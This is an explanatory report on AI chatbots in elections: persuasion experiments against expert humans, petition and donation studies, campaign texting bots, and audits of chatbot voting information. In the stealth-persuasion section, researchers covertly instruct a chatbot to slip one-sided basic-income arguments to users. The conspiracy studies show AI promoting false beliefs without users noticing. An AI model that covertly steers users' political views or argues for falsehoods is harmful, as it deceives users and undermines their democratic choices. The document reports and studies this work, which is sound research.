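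People can learn about politics from a chatbot even when it isn't set up to debunk false claims. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) compared talking with an AI to searching the web in trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Talking with an AI increased belief in true political information and reduced belief in false information about as much as searching did. A chatbot therefore offers convenience more than extra knowledge to a voter who would otherwise have searched carefully.

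*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Telling the model to be accurate greatly reduced its ability to mislead people. This makes sense, because few true facts support a false theory. On a disputed policy such as the minimum wage, plenty of true facts support each side, so the same instruction would do much less to prevent a one-sided argument.

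## Does AI persuade better than skilled people, and do people act on it?

Campaigns already employ people to persuade voters, so a chatbot changes little for them unless it does the job better or more cheaply. In early comparisons, AI was not clearly more persuasive than people. Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 people and found that AI and human communicators influenced attitudes and behavior about equally, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* Their analysis appeared in 2023, so it covers systems much weaker than today's.

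*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against professional political consultants. In the study, 4,955 Americans read short messages on three disputed issues. GPT-4's messages were two to three points more persuasive on a 100-point scale, but it beat the consultants only when arguing for right-leaning positions, such as the claim that American elections are rigged. The two were about equally persuasive when arguing for left-leaning positions. This may be because the consultants were worse at writing for the right than for the left.

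A single message can't answer an objection. Later experiments therefore put AI and skilled people into live conversations.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The UK government's AI Security Institute supported the work.

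The first three experiments covered ten British policy positions, using the usual before-and-after ratings and a control group. Software connected each participant to an AI or a live person, without telling them which, and the two took turns typing, usually for about 14 minutes. The persuading AIs, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, had instructions to lead with information, the approach Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective in the *Science* study.

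The researchers tried hard to give people a fair chance. To find talented amateurs, they held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed across 9,475 conversations, and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The most persuasive person in each of these groups won £1,000.

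The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, and the AI's lead over it, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Persuaders | Number of people | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. In the first two experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed the position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with people, depending on the group.

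Skill clearly matters, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as random laypeople did. But when Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, the best was 9.9 points, four below the AI. These estimates can't rule out a rare person who is as persuasive as the AI. Debaters held about 18 conversations each in the first experiment, too few to measure one person precisely, so the statistical method pulls each person's estimate toward the group's average. Without that adjustment, a handful of people scored above the AI, though no more than would be expected by chance.

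Human persuaders were no more persuasive when they took a warmer approach than when they relied mainly on facts. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the participant's values or careful listening than on facts. The AI's lead over these warmer conversations was 6 points.

### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues tested two ways of closing the gap, one of which was to train the people. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the participant. They could also look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

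After coaching, the debaters' messages were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead over them in the same experiment fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterward. About half of that drop came from the AI being slightly less persuasive the second time.

The other approach was to slow down the AI and shorten its messages. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI began answering in under a second and wrote 294 words. The researchers therefore made some of the AIs wait about 92 seconds before replying and keep their messages to about 51 words on average.

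Models are bad at hitting a word count, so the researchers reset the target every day. If *E* is the desired average, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of conversations completed, the new target is (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*). For example, if the desired average is 51 words and the model has averaged 70 over the first quarter of the conversations, the new target is (51 − 17.5) / 0.75, or about 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

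Under these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The same models without the limits were 4.2 points more persuasive. Because the researchers assigned the limits at random, this is strong evidence that the AI's lead depends on how much it can write in the time available.

It is less certain that the extra factual claims make the AI more persuasive. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

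But the coached debaters don't fit the pattern well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, and if that was a 54% increase, they went from roughly three claims to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as they were. Either each of the debaters' claims persuaded people more, or something else they did added several points to their effect. The researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so they can't say whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims make it likelier that one will persuade, or whether a long list simply looks like a strong case.

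Accuracy seems to matter little to persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Both accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

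These are correlations, but a randomized study of conspiracy theories had similar results. In the latest version of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) assigned 3,996 Americans to talk with an AI that argued for or against a theory they were unsure about. Those who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward, than those who heard it debunked. Voters therefore can't be relied on to notice when a chatbot is making things up, and the accuracy of its arguments depends mostly on the people who build and instruct it. The study also found that a later correction could undo the damage, but someone has to provide it.

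### Typed arguments between strangers

All these contests took place in writing, which suits a language model better than it suits debaters, who train to speak, or canvassers, who mostly work face to face. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI, and nobody could start typing until the participant had replied. A volunteer in a real texting campaign can paste in prepared answers, which would offset some of the AI's advantage in speed. A voice conversation would remove more of it, since listening to 294 words takes longer than skimming them.

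Text is still a realistic setting for a campaign. American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that some were trying AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

The participants and persuaders were also strangers to each other. A text from a friend, or from a local politician the voter has met, may persuade more than any number of facts. As in the other chatbot experiments, the participants were paid volunteers, who may react differently from people who would never sign up to argue with a stranger. Many took part several times, but the AI was already more persuasive than the human persuaders in their first session.

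Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to what AI seems to have achieved outside the lab, and places current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional. This is compatible with the experiments because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, holding attention and swaying whole audiences. A model can be better than any person at arguing in a chat and still be mediocre at getting people to start one.

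### Signatures and donations

A campaign needs people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. The two British petition experiments, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as proportional representation, police use of facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The conversations raised the share who signed by about 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other.

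The second of these experiments, in March 2026, compared eight strategies for getting people to act:

- describing the problem vividly to arouse empathy or outrage
- helping people make a concrete plan for when and how to act
- telling them that they are the kind of person who acts on their values
- leading them from small commitments to larger ones
- asking them to imagine regretting it if they did nothing
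- giving them facts about the issue
- giving them facts about what one person's action achieves
- letting the model choose freely among all of these

All eight did better than the approach that is best at changing attitudes, but they differed little from one another. Providing more information increased the effect on attitudes, as in earlier studies, but there was no evidence that it increased the effect on actions.

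A made-up example shows how there can be no clear link between a chatbot's effect on attitudes and its effect on actions. Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot about a petition, and 60 of them already give it the highest rating on a seven-point scale. One chatbot urges people to sign, and 18 supporters sign who otherwise wouldn't have. Signing rises by 18 percentage points, but the average attitude doesn't change because those supporters already gave the highest rating. A second chatbot moves 20 opponents from 2 to 4, which raises the average attitude by 0.4 points but doesn't lead anyone to sign.

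A weak link between attitudes and actions might still exist but be hard to detect, because the eight strategies produced nearly the same number of signatures. The safe conclusion is that a chatbot's effect on opinion is a poor guide to its effect on behavior.

In the conspiracy study, too, changing people's beliefs did not always change what they did. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post after their conversation with the AI. Both the AI that debunked the theory and the AI that promoted it changed what people believed. The debunking AI also greatly improved their posts, but the promoting AI had little effect on them. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately find plausible.

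In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI or professional fundraisers were better at persuading people to donate to Save the Children. The professionals were 18 canvassers, paid £140 an hour, from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best in the earlier rounds. Its only instruction on strategy was to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Afterward, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

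Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The share of participants who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The gap of 14.7 pence is well established, but the ratio is uncertain. The canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could be two or ten. Linch objects that gifts of less than a pound may not tell us much about real donations. The firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and people may think harder about £36 of their own money than about a bonus they received minutes earlier.

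The experiment also doesn't show why the AI did better. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about. The biggest difference was in helping them plan when and how to give, although the AI's instructions gave it a different strategy. People who had been persuaded probably rated their partner highly on everything.

### What remains after months

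In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from all four experiments. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people, roughly two-thirds of the total, rated the same positions again five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

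The AI therefore kept about 14% of its initial effect. In the *Science* study, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so most of the loss seems to come early, with a slow decline afterward. Some changes last longer. Linch points out that the drop in conspiracy beliefs after conversations with GPT-4 was still there two months later. A specific false belief may stay corrected once someone has seen why it is false, but people hear new arguments about tax or immigration every week, which can change their opinions again.

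The remaining 1.9 points are small, but they add to the evidence that participants were not just being polite. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the follow-up was not preregistered.

About four and a half months after the conversations, participants received another £1 bonus and the same choice about donating it. Neither the conversations with the AI nor those with a canvasser still had a detectable effect on donations. The charity kept the money from the first round, however, so even a temporary effect can matter if people act before it fades.

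### What this implies for turnout and votes

Neither the petition experiments nor the contests with experts measured whether anyone voted, or for whom. To gain a vote, a campaign needs a person to prefer its candidate and to turn out. The attitude results are mainly evidence about preference, and the petition and donation results are mainly evidence about turnout. Since the two kinds of effect don't seem to be correlated, nobody can convert a 13-point change of opinion into a number of votes.

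The petition results suggest that a campaign might gain more by using a chatbot to mobilize its own supporters than to argue with opponents, especially in a presidential race, where few people will change sides. But voting is harder than signing a petition. Participants could sign within a minute of the conversation, in a window the researchers showed them, while a voter has to remember days later, find time and perhaps stand in line. The follow-up on donations also gives reason for doubt, because it asked for a new decision four and a half months after the conversation and found no effect. That is a long gap, though, and a chatbot that texts supporters on election morning would need to influence them only until the polls close.

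All of these experiments tested whether people could be persuaded to do something. There is no comparable evidence on whether a chatbot can talk people out of voting, which may be easier because they only have to stay at home. Researchers could not ethically test this in a real election.

To test whether a conversation can increase turnout, a nonpartisan group could randomly assign registered American voters to a conversation about voting or about something else, then check state records to see who voted. If about half of the control group voted, the researchers would need roughly 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point increase in turnout, or about 1,600 in each to detect a five-point increase. Because the turnout data would come from official records, participants couldn't skew it by telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Ballots are secret, so researchers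 would still need surveys or comparisons of whole precincts to measure the effect on which candidate people chose.

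## Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

A political message can change a vote only if the voter receives it and then accepts it, as the political scientist John Zaller described in 1992. Researchers pay participants in survey experiments to talk with a chatbot, so these studies measure only acceptance. If a chatbot persuades 20% of the people who discuss a policy with it, but only 1% of voters have that discussion, it persuades two voters in every 1,000.

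### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put a price on both steps. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published the final version in 2026. Their formula is:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on each person reached

Two survey experiments with more than 10,000 Americans measured acceptance. In one, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college tuition for immigrants without legal status by about 13 percentage points. About five points remained five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot said it was an AI or claimed to be human. The other experiment compared a newer Claude model with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the chatbot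 was again no more persuasive than the ads.

To find out what it costs to reach people, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot, then more ads offering $1 for a conversation. They also worked out the price of a conversation on Prolific, a paid survey website. The table compares these routes with a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip.

| Route | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
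|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The YouTube ad has such a small effect in the table because Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of the video's lasting effect would survive outside a survey. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners for estimates, which ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect.

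Which method looks cheaper depends on these assumptions. With the median estimate of 14%, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If conversations outside a survey worked half as well as paid ones, the chatbot would cost between $96 and $147. The researchers saw signs of such a difference, since people who came through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than those on Prolific. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published version's range as $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That comparison is poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper, but it shows that the cost of getting someone's attention can cancel out a large advantage in persuasion.

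Chen and colleagues also concluded that chatbots are harder to use on a large scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so a chatbot could gain only 5,500 votes there, while a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000. Their evidence from Meta is less clear. Of 8,253 people who saw an ad offering $1, 73 had a conversation of at least two messages. If 130 million adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate, the chatbot would gain about 57,000 votes, or 4.4 per 10,000 people who see the ad, almost the same as YouTube's 5. But the researchers say this may be an upper limit, because people may respond more readily to a university than to a campaign.

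In the August 2025 experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, chatbots running newer models were about one and a half times as persuasive as an ad. If that advantage lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49. A company that already runs a popular chatbot could save far more, because it doesn't have to pay to reach its own users.

### Eight weeks with a secretly biased chatbot

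Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what such a company could achieve. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice conversations and other features of the leading products, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Participants could import the preferences their usual chatbot had stored, and they used the new one for four weeks before the experiment began.

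Velez and colleagues then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026, they paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations on any subject. Everyone also had a conversation in the final survey.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Secretly told to argue against the user's view of basic income | Impressions of autumn |
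| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Impressions of autumn |
| One overt conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against the user's view of basic income |

The secret instruction told the chatbot to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It could then add a sentence or two for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, it had to avoid the subject.

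The researchers chose basic income partly because many people have no firm opinion of it. It also comes up naturally in conversation. Economic problems and everyday questions about money and work together made up about 6% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote basic income, as a response to job losses caused by AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs a nonprofit that has studied it.

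Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the single overt conversation. The stealth effect was barely statistically significant on the researchers' planned one-sided test. It equals 0.05 points on a five-point scale, the same shift Coppock and colleagues found in candidates' ratings after people watched campaign ads. When the researchers treated a payment of $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal, stealth persuasion moved 1% of people to the chatbot's side and the overt conversation moved 21%. The confidence interval for the 1% runs from −1.6% to 3.7%, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

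### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's 92,308 conversations, and after five weeks it had done so with just a third of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for every user in all three groups. This nearly doubled the share who encountered basic income, but 40% of the stealth group still never did.

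Low exposure explains only part of the result. Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation containing the assigned argument. If the instruction affected only the people who had such a conversation because of it, its average effect on them was about 0.07 SD (0.034 divided by 0.51), still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

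More exposure did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive either. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to bring up basic income. The third of the group with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. The passages that named basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Two short asides in two months is very little exposure, so the experiment can't show what effect twenty would have.

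Timing probably explains part of the gap too. The overt conversation ended just before participants gave their final ratings, whereas the stealth group might have read its last argument weeks earlier. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD for those the argument reached. These figures are only suggestive, because the researchers selected this group afterward, based on what people chose to talk about. The overt effect would also have faded with time. If a third of it remained after a month, as in the US presidential experiment by Lin and colleagues, it would be 0.12 SD, still more than three times the stealth effect.

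An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle, because a hidden instruction changed opinions when the subject was already under discussion. For about a week in July, the chatbot gave some users a one-sided case that social media is good for mental health and others a balanced account. The researchers paid people to discuss the subject, so the chatbot didn't have to wait for it to come up. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and was no longer detectable after nine weeks.

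### What users noticed

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot felt biased (0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying this could drive away customers, and that pushing harder would make the effort easier to detect.

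The commercial risk is real but hard to judge from these results. The differences were only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and the stealth group trusted the platform as much as everyone else. That group also sent about as many messages, but this is a poor test of loyalty because participants were paid to have conversations. Participants had also agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, so they may have been more alert than ordinary customers.

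The bias was much more obvious in the overt conversation, which people rated 1.28 SD more biased than the control conversation. A company that used open argument to persuade people would therefore risk becoming known for it.

### How far the result carries over

Stealth persuasion was probably easier in the experiment than it would be in an election, because basic income is an unsettled issue, participants were paid to keep talking, and the researchers changed the platform to create more opportunities for persuasion.

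Other features made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to persuade, although such training had made open-weight models more persuasive in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Most participants never tried the platform's more advanced model, Claude Sonnet 5, and stayed with DeepSeek V3.2, which had been less persuasive in an earlier test. The chatbot also had difficulty arguing against basic income. It often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubt, while its arguments in favor were usually more direct.

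A company could also choose which sources its chatbot relied on, or slant its answers on many political subjects instead of waiting for users to raise a particular one. That would reach more users but leave more evidence for outside auditors.

The experiment doesn't show how long the stealth effect lasts. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but canceled it because the initial effect was so small. The effect in the last few days before an election matters most, and a company could save its effort for then.

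### A worked example with one million voters

Suppose one million people vote on a ballot measure similar to basic income. The numbers of people reached are assumptions, and the shares persuaded come from the experiment.

| | Stealth persuasion | Overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People reached (assumed) | 200,000 users of one chatbot | 5,000 |
| Share who move | 1% | 21% |
| Votes moved | 2,000 | 1,050 |
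| Range, from the confidence interval | −3,200 to 7,400 | 845 to 1,245 |

The much weaker method changes more votes because it reaches 40 times as many people. The 1% already accounts for users who never encountered the argument, so it doesn't need to be reduced for them. Each voter who switches from "no" to "yes" changes the margin by two votes, so 2,000 switches would change it by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points.

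Both totals are probably too high for a real campaign. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. A company that wanted the measure to pass would argue only in favor, and many of its users would already agree. If half of them already agreed, stealth persuasion would gain about 1,000 votes and overt conversations would gain about 525, not counting any supporters who would otherwise have changed their minds.

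The numbers would be smaller still in a race between well-known candidates. In the US presidential experiment by Lin and colleagues, about one person in 25 switched their stated vote after an overt conversation with a chatbot they disagreed with. At that rate, 5,000 such conversations would change 200 votes. Nobody has measured stealth persuasion in a candidate race. If its effect shrank in the same proportion as that of overt persuasion, the 2,000 votes would become about 380.

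About 9,500 overt conversations on the ballot measure would produce as many votes as stealth persuasion does in the example, which is 2,000. Those conversations would reach just under 1% of the example's voters, and campaigns have already started conversations with about that share of the people they contact.

### Campaign chatbots that answer texts

Campaigns don't own popular chatbots, so they have to start conversations with voters themselves. Some do this by text message, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). A person usually writes and sends the opening text, and an AI takes over when the voter replies. The company Convos advises campaigns to send a single sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, its co-founder Andrew Missey contrasts this with the usual block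 of information followed by a link.

Both parties used AI in 2026. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters because he wanted people to feel heard. Republicans have generally adopted AI faster than Democrats. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), one Republican operative expected AI agents to start phoning voters to persuade them.

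Several reports suggest that few voters respond. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, a Democratic-aligned group hired Convos to text more than a million voters. The texts led to over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, or about one for every 100 people contacted, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign whose chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another texting company, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, so by his figures 0.5–2% of the people contacted have a long conversation. The Meta ad that offered $1 started a conversation with about 0.9% of the people who saw it.

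If one conversation in 25 changed a vote, the Wisconsin chatbot would have gained about 400 votes from a million people contacted, or one vote per 2,500 people. Ordinary campaign contact near a general election persuades perhaps one person in 800. The chatbot might do better in a court race, where voters know less about the candidates. If one conversation in ten changed a vote, it would have gained 1,000 votes. The effect could also be smaller, because many people who reply to a campaign already support it, and a few texts are a weaker treatment than the long conversations in the experiments. Chris Taylor, the candidate the group backed, won by a large margin anyway.

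Campaigns also have reasons besides persuasion to use these chatbots. The chatbots answer questions at any hour and in many languages, and they collect what voters tell them, which campaigns use to shape later messages. The petition experiments suggest that they may also be better at getting supporters to vote than at winning over opponents. A campaign could measure the effect on turnout by leaving a random tenth of its list out of the AI program and comparing the two groups afterward, but none seems to have published such a test.

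The main danger for a campaign is that its chatbot speaks for the candidate. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that voters may receive false information, or promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win works for progressive groups, told NPR that people can lead chatbots to write "some pretty horrific things". Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters at all. He thinks a disclaimer would help a lot but defeat the purpose of personal texting.

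### The case against alarm, and close elections

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet* that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. Party loyalty, social identity and experience shape how voters interpret new information, and voters usually adjust their views only slightly. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, yet studies keep finding that political advertising has small effects. Even a very persuasive chatbot has to compete with other campaign messages for voters' attention.

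Simon and Altay also answer the objection that influence builds up through repetition. They cite a 2023 study by Aggarwal and colleagues, in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The campaign had a small but measurable effect on turnout. In another experiment, removing political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. This is good evidence about ads, which people can easily ignore, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that they choose to consult.

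Simon and Altay published their paper in July 2025, five months before *Nature* and *Science* published the large chatbot experiments. Simon has since accepted that AI is a good persuader. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting attention is much harder. The experiment by Velez and colleagues, which came out almost three months later, supports him. The chatbot moved people by 0.36 SD when it had their attention, but by about a tenth of that when it had to wait for an opportunity to persuade them.

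Tadepalli goes further, arguing that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the 2026 midterms. Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated ads, but polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If the ads had produced a late swing that the polls partly missed, the polls should have underestimated Republicans instead. The polling error is evidence against a large effect but not a small one, and it has little bearing on conversational AI, which few campaigns used.

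The reply to Simon and Altay is that small shifts can decide close elections. In 2000, a margin of 537 votes out of nearly six million in Florida decided the presidential election. Velez and colleagues write that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

This doesn't contradict the case against alarm, because in a race that close, bad weather or a poorly designed ballot could also decide the result. But rival campaigns can see most of each other's ads and respond to them, so their efforts partly cancel out, whereas they might not know that a chatbot was biased against them. A company that secretly biased a popular chatbot would push voters in one direction in every close race at once. However, it would have to keep the bias secret while millions of users saw the chatbot's answers, and it would gain very little in races that weren't close.

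Simon's argument about attention applies least to people who choose to ask a chatbot about an election. The July test on social media suggests that a one-sided answer can persuade them without stating its purpose, though few conversations are like this.

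## What do voters ask chatbots, and what are they told?

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026, about 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That is about 20 million people, or roughly one in six chatbot users. Most of this group wanted information about candidates or issues.

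The number who read AI-written answers about the election was probably higher, because Google shows an AI summary above the results of many searches, and people who read one may not count that as using a chatbot.

### How many people ask for advice?

AI companies count conversations instead of people, which produces much smaller figures. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September and found that about 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot, were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts that share above 5% on Election Day.

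The survey and the company's figures are compatible. If 100 chatbot users each have 60 conversations in the weeks before an election, they have 6,000 in all. If 16 of them ask about the election in two conversations each, then 16% of users have asked about it, but in only 32 conversations, or 0.53% of the total.

The figures also depend on what counts as politics. In the September week, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses Anthropic's data from April and May, found that politics was the main subject of about half a percent. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that 5–18% of queries were political in two other collections, one from Grok and one of conversations donated by ChatGPT users.

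People rarely ask outright how they should vote. Such requests appeared in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in September, or one in 50 of those about elections. That estimate is based on at most 25 conversations. Free Systems similarly found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. After the midterms, Anthropic reported that people were much more likely to want help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters also seem easiest to persuade in these kinds of contest.

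A chatbot can also move from giving information to giving advice during a conversation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Democrat who sent Claude a photograph of her Los Angeles ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined, but after she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, to help stop a Republican. Robert Siebelink, choosing among 61 candidates for governor of California, asked Claude which ones best matched his values and finished his ballot in under half an hour. A count of people who ask "Who should I vote for?" could leave out conversations like his.

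### Are answers about voting correct?

Chatbots correctly answer most questions about when, where and how to vote. Bode and Groome report that when Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots on these questions and on eligibility, about 92–95% of answers were accurate for most kinds of question. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. American election offices surely publish more in Spanish than in Chinese, so a shortage of material in other languages doesn't easily explain the difference.

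Other audits found very different error rates. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned one of the largest, which covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products, according to Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the audit's results for October. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* covers two rounds of tests by the States United Democracy Center. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI.

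| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greene | Inaccurate answer about voting | about 5–8% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate answer about voting | 13.9% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| States United, 2025 | Verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google AI), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
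| Forum AI, May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | nearly 36% |

Much of the difference between the audits' results comes from what the auditors asked and what they counted. Forum AI asked about elections as a news topic, which leaves more room for error than a question about a deadline. States United found no factual errors in 2026, but ChatGPT left candidates out of 88.9% of its lists for gubernatorial primaries. A list like this may contain no false statements, but a voter who relies on it may never hear of the candidate they would have preferred. Fewer than 40% of responses linked to a state election website, and States United considers such links the most important measure of how useful an answer is.

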